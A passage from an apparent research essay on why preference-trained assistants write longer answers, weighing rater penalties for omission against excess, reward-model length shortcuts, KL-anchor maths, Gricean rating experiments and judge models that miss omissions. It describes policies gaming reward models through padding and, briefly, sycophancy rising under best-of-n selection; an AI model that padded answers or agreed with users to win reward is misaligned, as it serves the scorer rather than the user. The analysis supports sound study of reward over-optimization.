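The researchers tested this idea on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. They sampled several answers to each prompt and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Drawing more samples led to more agreement on prompts where agreeing answers had the higher average score, and to less agreement where correcting answers did. This supports the mechanism, although the researchers measured agreement rather than length and selected from samples without retraining the model.

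### A reward that peaks and a reward that keeps rising

The shift of 144 words came from a reward that rises with every word, which an asymmetric loss does not produce. A reward model that learned the loss accurately would give its highest score at the best length, which is 267 words at a penalty ratio of 4 to 1, and training could not raise the score by making answers longer than that.

A reward model can also learn the simpler rule that longer answers are better. In real preference data, raters often prefer longer answers, and the rule may fit the comparisons well enough when most of the answers are shorter than ideal. But the rule sets no limit on length, so the answers get longer each time the anchor is weakened.

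The table compares two reward models that both have a slope of 0.002 per word at 200 words. One keeps that slope at every length. The other's slope falls steadily to zero at 267 words and then becomes negative. As before, the starting lengths are normally distributed, with a mean of 200 words and a standard deviation of 60.

| Anchor strength β | Average length if the reward keeps rising | Average length if the reward peaks at 267 words |
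|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 272 | 235 |
| 0.05 | 344 | 246 |
| 0.025 | 488 | 254 |
| 0.01 | 920 | 261 |

At β = 0.1, the two columns are so close that someone who saw only one trained model might not be able to tell which reward produced it. As the anchor weakens, answers under the rising reward eventually reach 920 words, while those under the peaked reward level off near 267.

If raters' unequal penalties cause the excess, it should be greatest when the user's needs are unclear and small when they are clear, and it should level off with further training. If a learned length shortcut causes it, even the question about the capital of France should get a longer answer, and answers should keep growing with further training. A developer could correct the shortcut by improving the reward model, but even a reward model that predicted the raters perfectly would reproduce their unequal penalties.

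The contrast is not clear-cut, because the shortcut's effect depends on *s*². A model's answers may vary more in length when the prompt is vague, and the shortcut would then also add more words to those answers. Suppose the starting lengths have a standard deviation of 30 words for a clear prompt and 60 for a vague one. The same *k* and β add 36 words to answers to the clear prompt and 144 to answers to the vague one, although the reward per extra word is the same for both. A convincing test would compare clear and vague prompts for which the starting model's answers vary equally in length.

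In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) varied the strength of the anchor. They trained 2.8-billion-parameter models with DPO on dialogue and summarisation data, with β, which sets that strength, at 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05. Weaker anchors led to longer answers on average, and the answers were about twice as long as those the raters had compared. Three settings are too few to show whether the growth would level off, and both kinds of reward should produce some lengthening. But answers this long are hard to explain if the models learned accurately from raters who saw mostly much shorter ones.

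Park and colleagues also measured how answer length related to the reward implied by the trained policy. The relation was weak or absent among answers in the original data, but length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in reward among answers the trained models wrote. A developer who checked only the original data would have missed most of the shortcut.

Reward models are generally less reliable on answers unlike their training data. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, using a stronger model in place of human judges. Their reward model matched the stronger model's judgments on about 76% of pairs when the answers used only word choices that were plausible under the training data, and on 58% when the answers included implausible ones. Answers with implausible word choices became more common as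 training went on. So even if raters' comparisons correctly put the reward's peak at 267 words, the reward might rise again beyond the lengths the raters had seen.

### Where the assumptions matter

In many reward models, reward probably doesn't rise in a straight line with length. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, fitted a flexible curve to length and reward. Reward rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then flattened, and in some cases fell slightly. An asymmetric loss would also produce a rise followed by a plateau, so the shape alone does not identify the cause. The preferred answers in this family of dialogue data average only about 80 tokens, so the curve provides little evidence about answers several times longer.

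Assuming that answer lengths follow a normal distribution is an even worse approximation. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers drew 100 answers to each of 1,000 real chat prompts. On average, the standard deviation of the lengths of answers to the same prompt was slightly larger than their mean, and the 99th percentile was almost 11 times the median. In *Robust Length Prediction*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) likewise found that the lengths were consistent with a heavy-tailed distribution, in which extreme values are much more common than under a normal curve.

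If answer lengths are heavy-tailed, a KL penalty can do almost nothing to stop a model from gaining reward by writing longer answers. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the average of a heavy-tailed quantity can be raised by any amount with almost no KL divergence from the original distribution. This works by making extreme answers slightly more frequent and leaving nearly all the others alone. Suppose a model writes 10,000 words in one answer out of 10,000. Raising that to one in 100 adds about 100 words to the average, for a KL divergence of about 0.04. Shifting a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 60 words by the same 100 words requires a KL divergence of about 1.4, nearly 40 times as much.

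For a reward that keeps rising in a straight line, *k* × *s*²/β then no longer holds. The exponential grows faster than the heavy tail shrinks, so no optimum exists unless something else limits the length. In practice, developers cap the number of tokens, and the reward may flatten. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 answers with one open reward model and found no sign of heavy tails in the rewards, but those answers were at most 133 tokens long, so the test did not cover extreme lengths. The average may also be misleading, because a shortcut could raise it through a few extremely long answers while the typical answer barely changed.

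Training may not reach the optimum, as work on abstention shows for the decision whether to answer at all. The formula is best read as a guide to the direction of the change and what makes it larger.

The last assumption is that answers differ only in length. Good answers are often longer because they contain more of what the user needed, so training for quality will lengthen answers too. Suppose a reward model ignored length, its scores had a standard deviation of 0.2, and their correlation with length was 0.6 because the better answers were longer. With the same β and the same spread of lengths, and assuming that scores and lengths are jointly normal, training would add the same 144 words. Longer answers after training therefore don't prove either unequal penalties or a shortcut. Penalizing length is not a sure fix either, because it can shift the pressure to another flaw, an effect that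 Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution.

The content of the added words should help show whether unequal penalties or a learned preference for length produced them. Unequal penalties would lead an assistant to add points that some users might plausibly want, such as the time for a hard yolk. They give it no reason to repeat the time for a soft yolk in different words, because repetition cannot repair an omission. A reward model that has learned "longer is better" would reward both kinds of addition.

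## Do raters mind omission more than excess?

The 4-to-1 penalty in the examples so far was an assumption. Psychologists have measured something close to a real ratio, though they used simple spoken instructions and were testing the maxim of quantity, a rule of conversation that the philosopher Paul Grice proposed in 1975. The maxim says that speakers should give as much information as the exchange requires, and that they should not give more. Omission breaks the first half and excess breaks the second. According to Davies and Katsos (2013), in *Are speakers and listeners ‘only moderately Gricean’?*, Grice called the second half disputable but added that needless information can mislead listeners, who assume that the speaker had a reason for including it.

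### A phrase missing or a phrase too many

In *Do speakers and listeners observe the Gricean Maxim of Quantity?*, Engelhardt, Bailey and Ferreira (2006) asked 22 students to rate spoken instructions from 1 to 5. Each student saw photographs of a few objects before and after one of them had moved, heard an instruction, and judged how well it described what to do. A 1 meant the instruction was incorrect, a 3 meant it was adequate, and a 5 meant it could not be better.

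If the photograph shows two apples, one of them on a towel, "put the apple in the box" leaves out which apple to move. If it shows only one apple, "on the towel" is unnecessary in "put the apple on the towel in the box." The omission and the excess are each one short phrase, so their penalties are easy to compare.

Leaving a necessary phrase out of an instruction lowered its average rating by 1.55 points, from 4.35 to 2.80. In a follow-up experiment, adding a needless phrase lowered the rating by only about 0.35 points (from 4.69 and 4.64 for the concise instructions to 4.41 and 4.21 for the wordier ones), and the difference was not statistically significant. Engelhardt and colleagues concluded that listeners judge over-description no worse than concise description.

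That conclusion goes further than the data. The researchers ran the follow-up because some concise instructions in the first run were themselves incomplete, telling the listener to put an apple "on the towel" when it was already on one. Where the instructions didn't have this fault, students in the first run rated the extra phrase 0.61 points lower (4.30 against 4.91), a statistically significant difference. With so few listeners, a real penalty of 0.35 could easily fail a significance test.

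Davies and Katsos suspected that the design had made listeners lenient. The scenes were cluttered, so extra detail might have helped. The apple on its towel was the most eye-catching thing in the picture, which made it natural to mention the towel. Listeners may also have given higher marks to anything more than adequate because "adequate" was the midpoint of the scale. Davies and Katsos repeated the experiment with 24 students, who rated how natural each instruction sounded. In a second experiment, another 24 students saw just four separate objects and heard a character ask for one of them. An excessive request was, for example, "the big star" when there was only one star.

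Listeners penalized both errors in both experiments. In the cluttered scenes, excess lowered the average rating from 4.71 to 4.10, and omission lowered it from 4.26 to 3.28. In the simple scenes, excess lowered it from 4.87 to 3.95, and omission lowered it from 4.70 to 3.51. The table gives the ratio of the two penalties in each experiment and the inclusion threshold that ratio would imply.

| Experiment | Penalty for omission | Penalty for excess | Cost ratio | Inclusion threshold |
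|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engelhardt and colleagues, first run | 1.55 | 0.61 | 2.5 | 28% |
| The same, with the follow-up's penalty for excess | 1.55 | 0.35 | 4.4 | 19% |
| Davies and Katsos, cluttered scenes | 0.98 | 0.61 | 1.6 | 38% |
| Davies and Katsos, simple scenes | 1.19 | 0.92 | 1.3 | 44% |

All four ratios are above 1, so the listeners minded omission more. But the ratios range from barely above 1 to 4, the ratio in the earlier examples, and they fall as the extra phrase becomes more clearly useless. Listeners like those in the last row would give an assistant little reason to pad its answers.

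These ratios treat a rating point as a unit of harm, which is at best a rough approximation, and they may be too high for ordinary omissions. Someone who hears "put the apple in the box" and sees two apples can't carry out the instruction, but someone who never hears about the cold water can still boil an egg. Davies and Katsos acknowledge that they can't tell whether listeners are lenient about excess or just intolerant of instructions that fail to pick out an object. They suggest comparing errors that don't cause such a failure. For example, a speaker could say that a client bought "the computer" when the client also bought a modem, or "the fast computer" when there was only one.

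On the other hand, one surplus adjective is a very mild form of excess. Participants in these experiments didn't have to find a cooking time among nine other facts, so the ratio for a whole answer could be higher or lower than any in the table.

### Costs that raters don't notice

Ratings can also miss harm that excess does. In another experiment, Engelhardt and colleagues tracked students' eyes as they moved real objects around a table. Students who heard "put the apple on the towel in the box" tended to glance at an empty towel, and they looked at the box about 300 milliseconds later than when they heard "put the apple in the box". They still almost always made the right move, and they seemed unaware of the extra glance. The researchers suggest that people who only rate an instruction may prefer the fuller one simply because it has more in it.

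Part of the delay comes from grammar, though, because "on the towel" briefly sounds like the place where the apple should go. "Put the red apple in the box" doesn't have this ambiguity. The experiment shows that a rater can overlook a problem caused by excess, but it doesn't show that every surplus phrase causes one.

Davies and Katsos found a delay that depends less on grammar. In their simple scenes, a needless adjective delayed the listener's rating by about half a second (1,421 milliseconds against 929), and a missing one delayed it by about a third of a second (1,320 against 968). The two delays did not differ significantly, yet listeners took fewer points off for the needless adjective. In the cluttered scenes, the extra phrase caused no delay.

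Later researchers have argued that redundancy often helps. Judith Degen and colleagues (2020), in *When Redundancy Is Useful*, modelled speakers who can't be sure that a listener will apply every word as intended. A colour word that looks redundant can then still raise the chance that the listener picks the right object. Paula Rubio-Fernandez (2016), in *How Redundant Are Redundant Color Adjectives?*, likewise argued that speakers add colour words where colour makes an object easier to find. If they are right, some of the leniency in these ratings is deserved, because a word that helps the listener find the apple isn't excess, even if the description would be unambiguous without it.

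An assistant's answer that repeats the name of the file it discusses may be redundant but still save the reader from a mistake. An experimenter who counts all repetition as excess will therefore underestimate how much raters dislike useless repetition.

### What Alexa users complained about

In *Human-AI Interactions Through A Gricean Lens*, Panfili, Duman and colleagues (2021) at Amazon looked for violations of Grice's maxims in conversations with the voice assistant Alexa. In 2019, 23 people talked to Alexa in a laboratory, rated its responses from 1 to 5 and explained many of their ratings. The researchers then reviewed 2,279 exchanges and marked 135 in which Alexa had arguably given too little information or too much.

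Participants objected when Alexa gave too little information but mostly didn't comment when it gave too much. One participant asked about different kinds of bananas, and Alexa announced "some examples" but named only red bananas. The participant rated this a 2 and wanted three or four kinds. Alexa got a 5 for reading out the entire first paragraph of Wikipedia's astronomy article before offering to stop. It got a 4 for a list of Paris restaurants that gave each one's distance from Seattle to a tenth of a mile.

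This result is more striking because the responses were spoken. One might expect people to be most likely to penalize excess in speech, since a listener can't skip a paragraph as a reader can and has to wait for it to finish or interrupt.

Several features of the study limit what this result can show. Panfili and colleagues decided which responses were too long by the standard of what a person would say. Participants may have had a different standard for a machine, and the researchers suggest that many saw Alexa as a window onto the internet. The researchers reported an average rating of 4.15 for the 135 exchanges, but no separate averages for responses that said too little and those that said too much. Participants were also following prompts on a screen, so their ratings are closer to a contractor's than to a customer's. Someone who needed a restaurant in Paris that evening might have minded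 the decimals.

Some participants did care about length. One gave a news summary a 5 and praised it for being short. Another asked about the weather and got the forecast plus an unrequested tip about Alexa's other skills. This person admitted they didn't always love the extra tips, but blamed that on "being cranky" and still gave the response a 5, so a developer who saw only the rating would miss the complaint.

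### Raters who stop reading

People who compare written answers can avoid some of the burden of excess text by not reading it. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) recorded how 300 people recruited online read 1,000 preference pairs from a public set of assistant conversations. The researchers blurred the text except around the mouse pointer, so the pointer's path showed which words each person had looked at. Each person judged ten pairs, and three people judged each pair.

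Participants rarely skipped words at the beginning of an answer, but they skipped more and more towards the end, especially in the answer they went on to reject. De Langis and colleagues infer that people often decide partway through. Participants who read less of the text did not disagree with each other more than those who read more.

Padding often comes at the end. In the egg example, the serving ideas and the offer to plan a week of breakfasts would probably come near the end of the long reply. A rater who has already chosen that reply may stop before reaching them and so spend almost no time on them, but a user who is still looking for the cooling step may have to read on.

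This is a reasonable inference, but de Langis and colleagues studied only annotators. Users skim as well, and they may stop once they have what they came for. The blurred text also made reading slower than usual, which could have encouraged skipping. The answers were short by current standards, averaging about 140 words and all under 340, so the study provides little evidence about how people read answers of a thousand words.

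Skipping doesn't necessarily make the penalties unequal, either. A rater who never reads the last paragraph will neither punish it for being useless nor reward it for being useful. If raters skipped needed and needless points equally often, both penalties would shrink but their ratio would stay the same. Skipping raises the ratio of the omission penalty to the excess penalty only if raters skip needless points more often. For example, a rater who minds both errors equally but reads every needed point and only half of the needless ones will behave as if omission deserved twice the penalty of excess. The inclusion threshold then falls from 50% to 33%. The ratio would also rise if raters noticed an answer's length without reading it all and took the length as a sign of thoroughness. De Langis and colleagues did not test either possibility.

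### Judge models that miss what isn't there

The evidence from people suggests that raters punish omission more than excess. Some recent experiments with judge models seem to point the other way.

In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied AI systems that listen to a medical consultation and draft the doctor's note. Companies often use a judge model to check these notes against the transcript. To find out what such judges miss, the researchers took notes they had already checked and repaired, removed one fact from some copies, such as a patient's allergy to an antibiotic, and added or altered one fact in others. A judge scored each note separately. The researchers measured how often the flawed note scored lower than its clean original, counting ties as half, so a judge that guessed would get 0.5.

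A judge that the researchers' company uses in production scored 0.886 at detecting additions and alterations but 0.518, close to chance, at detecting omissions.

The production judge is a poor test of the ability to detect omissions, though, because its prompt contained the line "omissions are NOT errors". Fox and colleagues removed the line, but the score on omissions stayed near chance, at 0.505. Adding an instruction to report omissions raised it only to 0.556. They also built eight simpler judges that differed in what they checked, how they answered and how many times the researchers ran them. The best had instructions to check for completeness, and its score combined eight attempts. It scored 0.939 on additions and alterations but 0.634 on omissions, and only 0.683 even when the missing fact was clinically critical.

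When this judge assessed notes one at a time, as it would in a clinic, it flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the clean ones. That difference is small enough to be due to chance, so in effect the judge did not penalize omissions.

In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness with lists. They studied models that write answer keys, such as every word in a list that contains a double letter. When they planted errors in these keys and asked models to review them, the models detected wrongly included entries six to seven times as often as missing ones. When the researchers subtracted the rate of false alarms on correct keys, the detection rate on one set of keys was 30 percentage points for wrong entries and 9 points for missing ones, and the 9 points could have been chance.

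Both groups give much the same explanation. Reviewers can see and question a wrong entry on the page, but they notice a missing one only if they think of it themselves.

Neither experiment measured how judges treat additions that are true but useless, such as the egg's protein content. The extra entries in the answer keys were wrong, and the conversation did not support the additions to the medical notes. A judge that checks every statement against the facts would find nothing wrong with the protein content. So a judge model may well ignore both omissions and harmless padding, and these results don't show which it would ignore more.

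The results may also depend on how much the judge reasons before answering. Fox and colleagues ran most of their judges without reasoning, to keep costs realistic. One of their prompts, which had the judge list the facts in the transcript and check each against the note, scored 0.546 on omissions without reasoning and 0.669 with it on held-out data.

### Noticing an error and penalizing it

People who mind omission and judges that overlook it are compatible, because an error can only cost an answer points if the rater notices it. The penalty that reaches the training data is the penalty the rater would apply to a known error, multiplied by the chance that the rater detects it. If *a* and *b* are the penalties for errors the rater has noticed, the cost ratio that the assistant experiences is

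(*a* × chance of noticing an omission) / (*b* × chance of noticing excess).

Suppose a rater minds omission four times as much as excess. If the rater notices every surplus point but only a quarter of the missing ones, the average penalties for the two errors are equal, and the inclusion threshold is 50% rather than 20%. If the rater were six times as likely to notice excess as omission, the average penalty for omission would be two thirds of the penalty for excess, and the threshold would rise to 60%. This rater would teach the assistant to leave things out, despite caring more about omissions.

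A low penalty may therefore mean that the rater missed the flaw, or that the rater noticed it but deducted nothing, and the two call for different remedies. The medical judge missed omissions even when instructed to check for completeness, so stronger wording would not help much. The Alexa user noticed the unwanted tip but deducted nothing, so pointing it out would not have changed the rating. The students who glanced at the wrong towel did not notice that the excess had hindered them.

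In the experiments where people punished omission, they could easily see that something was missing, because the photograph showed two apples or because Alexa promised examples and gave only one. A rater who saw only "About six minutes" might have no sign that anything was missing.

In a preference pair, one answer could hint at what the other leaves out, as the long reply does in the egg example. This would explain why the same kind of rater might punish omission heavily when comparing answers and hardly at all when scoring a single one. A checklist gives that hint more reliably because it lists what to look for.

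The evidence for checklists is fairly good. Fox and colleagues tried a judge that first extracted about 62 facts from the transcript and then checked the note for each one. The coverage part of its score reached 0.817 on omissions, well above the 0.634 of the best judge that read the note as a whole. A judge that scored several broad qualities separately got only 0.568, and one that used a looser checklist of about 25 items got 0.647. Judges apparently need a fairly complete list of concrete facts to look for.

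Even so, checking fact by fact left most omissions undetected. The best method flagged 36.9% of the notes with a missing fact, but also flagged 6.2% of the clean ones. A checklist written by a model also has its own omissions. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, GPT-5.1 was good at judging whether a given word fitted a rule but much worse at listing all the words that did. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.93 for judging and 0.67 for listing. With reasoning switched on, its listing score rose to 0.98, but that was for simple rules such as "contains a double letter", and no such rule determines what belongs in a good answer about eggs.

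There is less support for the idea that judges notice an omission when they see a more complete answer beside it. Fox and colleagues never showed their judges two notes at once. They cite an earlier benchmark, AbsenceBench, which gave models both the original document and an edited copy. The models were good at finding insertions, but their scores dropped by an average of 57% on omissions, so having the missing text available was evidently not enough. Choosing between two answers is easier than listing everything one of them lacks, because a vague sense that one covers more may be sufficient. But a judge that relies on that sense may reward length rather than coverage.

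People may be better at this. Fox and colleagues mention an experiment in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. The physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions, and about the same share of the factual errors. If raters in general do the same, the chances of noticing the two kinds of error roughly cancel out in the formula, and the ratio of the penalties stays the same in the training data. But one experiment with physicians is weak evidence about raters in general, and the errors again did not include true but useless content.

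Recordings of annotators suggest that few people compare answers point by point. In the data that de Langis and colleagues collected, only about 18% of readings went back and forth between the two answers, and annotators who did this were more likely to disagree with each other. To notice that one answer left out cold water, an annotator would usually have to remember that the other had mentioned it.

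However careful the rater is, a rival answer can reveal only the omissions that it avoids itself. If neither answer mentions the cold water, the pair gives the rater no clue that it is missing. A rival can also expose excess, since a good two-sentence reply shows that the other answer's ten paragraphs were unnecessary. Comparisons therefore raise the penalty for omission relative to the penalty for excess only if they increase the visibility of omissions by a larger factor than the visibility of excess. This seems likely when the rater can't tell which extras are useless, but none of these experiments measured it.

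A direct test would need complete answers, copies with a needed fact removed, and copies with a true but useless fact added. Some raters would score each answer alone, some would compare it with another answer, and some would use a checklist. All of them would write down anything they thought was missing or unnecessary. If visibility is the explanation, raters who see a fuller answer alongside should name the missing fact more often and take off more points for it on average, but raters who name it should penalize it about equally in every condition. If raters name it just as often when they see the answer alone, the explanation is wrong, and something about comparison itself must make them harsher.

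Until someone runs such a test, the rating format is a reason for caution about any single ratio of omission penalty to excess penalty. The well-known preference for longer answers in training data comes mostly from comparisons, where raters can sometimes notice that one answer lacks a point the other includes. A judge model that scores answers one at a time may barely penalize the same omission unless a rubric names the missing fact.

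## What do preference data show about length?

In preference pairs, the winning answers tend to be longer. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM-based Preference Evaluation*, found this pattern across 14 commonly used preference datasets. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, give average word counts. Among about 50,000 choices by users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models, winning answers averaged 192 words and losing ones 160. In a collection where GPT-4 was the judge, the averages were 325 and 239. However, *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports only a slight difference in length in human preference data.

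There are at least three possible explanations for the preference for longer answers. Longer answers may contain more of what users need, in which case raters are right to prefer them. Raters may be unsure what the user needs and choose the longer answer because they penalize omission more than excess. Or reward models, and perhaps hurried raters, may use length as a shortcut for quality. All three would make winning answers longer, but only the second would support the prediction from decision theory.

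### A reward for nothing but length

The best-known early evidence for a shortcut comes from *A Long Way to Go*, by Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023). They trained 7-billion-parameter models on three kinds of preference data: human choices between answers to web questions, upvotes on technical questions, and conversations with one model-written reply meant to be better and one meant to be worse. Training lengthened the answers in all three cases. On the web questions, the average rose from 100 tokens to 230.

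To find out how much of the gain in reward came from length, the researchers sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared rewards within each band. On the web questions, only 2% of the gain came from higher scores at the same length. The share was 27% for the conversations and 53% for the technical questions, where the starting answers were already close to the length limit.

They then replaced the reward model with a formula based only on length. The reward was highest at a target they chose, such as 156 tokens for the web questions, and lower for shorter or longer answers. Language models simulating human raters compared the trained models' answers with those from the starting model. The table shows how often each method won.

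| Data | Ordinary reward model | Reward for length alone | Longest of eight untrained answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web questions | 58% | 56% | 48% |
| Technical questions | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Conversations | 63% | 64% | 52% |

The length formula did about as well as a reward model trained on thousands of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues warn that the simulated raters may have been biased toward long answers, but that bias alone doesn't explain the last column. For the web questions, the longest of eight answers averaged 141 tokens and did no better than an ordinary answer, while answers from the model trained for length averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of the time. Training for length must have changed something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL anchor penalized repetitive text, so the model had to reach the target length by writing more descriptive answers. If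 so, some of the improvement was real, even though the reward wasn't based on content.

The original comparisons showed only a weak preference for longer answers, which won 56% of the time for web questions, 60% for technical questions and 63% for conversations. But when the reward models scored eight answers to the same prompt, the average correlation between score and length was 0.72 for web questions, 0.55 for technical questions and 0.67 for conversations. A correlation of 0.72 means that length accounts for about half of the variation in scores.

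A weak preference for longer answers can produce a strong correlation between length and reward if the reward model has learned little else. Winning 56% of comparisons corresponds to a score gap of only about 0.24 under the Bradley–Terry model. That gap dominates the scores if everything else the reward model has learned changes them by less. The reward model for web questions predicted only 61.5% of held-out choices correctly, so it had probably learned little about quality. Its most confident predictions nearly always favoured the longer answer, including most of the wrong ones.

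Singhal and colleagues tried to remove the shortcut by discarding pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often. For web questions, this nearly eliminated the correlation, but accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. For conversations, the correlation stayed at 0.62. The results were more encouraging for technical questions, where an assistant trained on the balanced data wrote shorter answers than it had at the start (148 tokens against 203), and the simulated raters preferred them to answers from ordinary training 57% of the time.

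Zhang and colleagues found that very little biased data can create a strong preference for a particular format. They removed every pair containing a list or bold text from a preference dataset, then added pairs in which the two answers were the same except that the winner used the format. When the added list pairs made up 0.7% of the data, the reward model's preference for lists rose from 51% to 77.5%. The same share of bold pairs raised its preference for bold text from 57.5% to 88%. The added pairs were probably so effective because their answers differed only in format. Real pairs seldom differ only in length, and in many of them a good short answer beats a longer one, so it may well take more than 0.7% of the data to teach a reward model to favor longer answers.

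### More words or more information?

Hu and colleagues asked ten reward models to score concise, ordinary and detailed answers from GPT-4. All ten gave the detailed answers the highest average score and the concise answers the lowest. But a detailed answer differs from a concise one in content as well as length, so Hu and colleagues proposed splitting an answer's appeal into two parts. Desirability covers qualities that don't depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and politeness. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which usually grows with length. They measured information mass by conditional entropy, roughly how hard the text is to predict from the question.

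One test of this split used GPT-4 to judge altered answers against ordinary ones. An answer copied three times lost more often than it won, though a judge that simply preferred more words would have chosen it. Answers full of broad, unrelated detail also lost heavily to ordinary answers of about the same length. Answers that covered the question in more detail won.

This is good evidence against a crude length shortcut in GPT-4. A milder one could still exist, because repeating an answer three times is an obvious fault that could outweigh a slight preference for length. Information mass also differs from value to the user. The protein content of an egg counts as information because nobody could predict it from a question about boiling time, but most people who ask that question don't need it. A judge may prefer the detailed answer because it meets more needs, or only because it might meet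 more needs.

Judges can use the amount of information in an answer as a shortcut for deciding whether it is correct. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) examined models that judge answers about images, and separated cases where the more informative answer was correct from cases where it was wrong. The judges chose correctly more than 65% of the time when the more informative answer was wrong in 32% of cases, but did only slightly better than guessing when the researchers raised that share to 50%. They had evidently relied on informativeness even when the more informative answer was wrong.

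### The same content in more words

A stricter test compares pairs of answers that have the same content but different wording. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) built such pairs for five features: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For length, they had GPT-4o answer 100 one-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena. They then told it to make each answer longer without changing anything else, and to shorten the longer version again. They compared these two rewrites with each other, rather than a rewrite with an original, so that any quirks from rewriting should appear in both.

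Three people judged each pair, and 89 pairs had a clear majority. The majority preferred the padded answer in 33.7% of those. With so few pairs, that figure could be off by about ten percentage points in either direction, but it would still be below half. Four reward models, all trained on the same widely used preference data, scored the padded answer higher 60.1% of the time on average.

The other features showed a similar split. Averaged over all five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. These averages include jargon, flattery and the other features as well as length, so they don't measure length bias specifically. Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges, and these models differed most from people on length and vagueness.

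Ordinary preference data can be misleading about jargon. When only one answer in a training pair contained jargon, that answer won 54.4% of the time. But when the researchers changed only the jargon, people chose the version with more of it about 21% of the time. One likely reason for the difference is that answers with jargon in ordinary data are better in other ways, perhaps because stronger models or more knowledgeable writers produced them. A reward model trained only on the ordinary pairs could easily learn to score jargon highly because it appears alongside those other qualities.

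Length is harder to explain this way. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that its correlation with human choices was about the same in the training data as in the rewritten pairs, so the reward models' preference for padding doesn't seem to be simply copied from their training data. It could have come from the language models that developers built them on, or from other features that tend to accompany length, but the study did not test these possibilities.

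The rewriting also changed content and wording. In the example that Bharadwaj and colleagues print, the longer version of a plain sentence about the benefits of exercise adds a recommendation of 30 minutes a day and a mention of cortisol, and it changes "strengthens muscles" to "muscular fortification". Some people may have rejected the longer version because it was stuffy. But the shorter version left out little, so a rater worried about omission had little reason to choose the longer one.

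To correct the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues created new training pairs. They took ordinary pairs in which neither answer had a given fault, used GPT-4o to add the fault to the losing answer, and kept the original winner. For length, they trained the reward models further on 1,000 of these pairs. The models then rated the padded answer higher about 45% of the time, down from 60%, and their average score on a general test of reward models barely changed.

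The effect on agreement with people is much less certain. On the length pairs, the models' rate of disagreement with the human majority fell by 3.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 17.8 points to a rise of 11.0. A model can choose padded answers less often and still choose them in the wrong cases. If people preferred the longer answer in a third of pairs and a reward model preferred it in a different third, their overall rates would match, but they would disagree on two thirds of the pairs. The remedy reduced disagreement more for jargon and vagueness, by 17 and 23 points respectively.

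### Newer reward models can penalize length

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models on school mathematics problems, where a solution can become longer without becoming more or less correct. Each problem had a wrong solution (184 words on average), a correct solution of similar length (171 words), and a verbose rewrite of the correct solution (477 words). The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the wrong one.

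| Reward model | Correct solution is concise | Correct solution is verbose |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen, 0.6 billion parameters | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen, 8 billion | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama, 8 billion | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama, 8 billion | 75.2% | 67.7% |

DeBERTa could not distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones when they were about equally long. It did well when the correct solution was verbose, but only because it favored longer solutions. The four newer models did worse when the correct solution was verbose, and the AllenAI model chose the wrong solution almost as often as the right one. Developers had trained them on data selected to remove the preference for length. Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can introduce a bias against length.

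The newer reward models penalize padded mathematics, but they don't prefer short solutions in general. When Fein and colleagues generated 64 ordinary solutions to each problem, the correlation between length and score was close to zero for all four models, ranging from −0.02 to +0.03. A small language model wrote the padded versions, with instructions to make them at least two or three times longer. It may have made them worse in other ways, and those flaws may have lowered their scores.

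Fein and colleagues also reduced the bias without retraining. They calculated the average difference between a reward model's internal activity on verbose and on concise correct solutions, then removed that component before the model computed its score. The AllenAI model's accuracy on verbose solutions rose from 56% to 76%, with no loss on concise ones. DeBERTa's accuracy on verbose solutions fell from 84% to 47%, which confirms that its earlier accuracy had depended on length.

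Bharadwaj and colleagues found that older Skywork models favoured padded answers to everyday questions. It's unclear whether the newer models differ because of their training or because mathematics is different from chat. The subject could matter because a reader might want some of the extra material in a padded answer about exercise, which is rarely true of a padded proof.

### Testing the three explanations

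Researchers can separate the explanations by changing one thing at a time, but not by counting words in existing pairs. The table shows what each explanation would predict if it were the only cause. The "more value" column assumes that raters penalize omission and excess equally.

| Change to an answer | Longer answers have more value | Raters fear omission | A length shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
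| Say the same thing in more words | No gain | No gain | Gain |
| Replace a needed fact with filler of equal length | Loss | Larger loss | No change |
| Add a point that the user might want but probably doesn't | Loss | Gain, if the chance is above the inclusion threshold | Gain |
| Add that point when the rater knows the user doesn't want it | Loss | Loss | Gain |

The first two changes can show whether raters use length as a shortcut, but only adding a point of doubtful value can show whether they fear omission. *Judging the Judges* tested two related changes on the same five judge models. In 50 pairs, the longer answer was a padded version of the shorter one, about 2.8 times as long, and the pair deserved a tie. In another 25, one answer was complete and the other broke off early.

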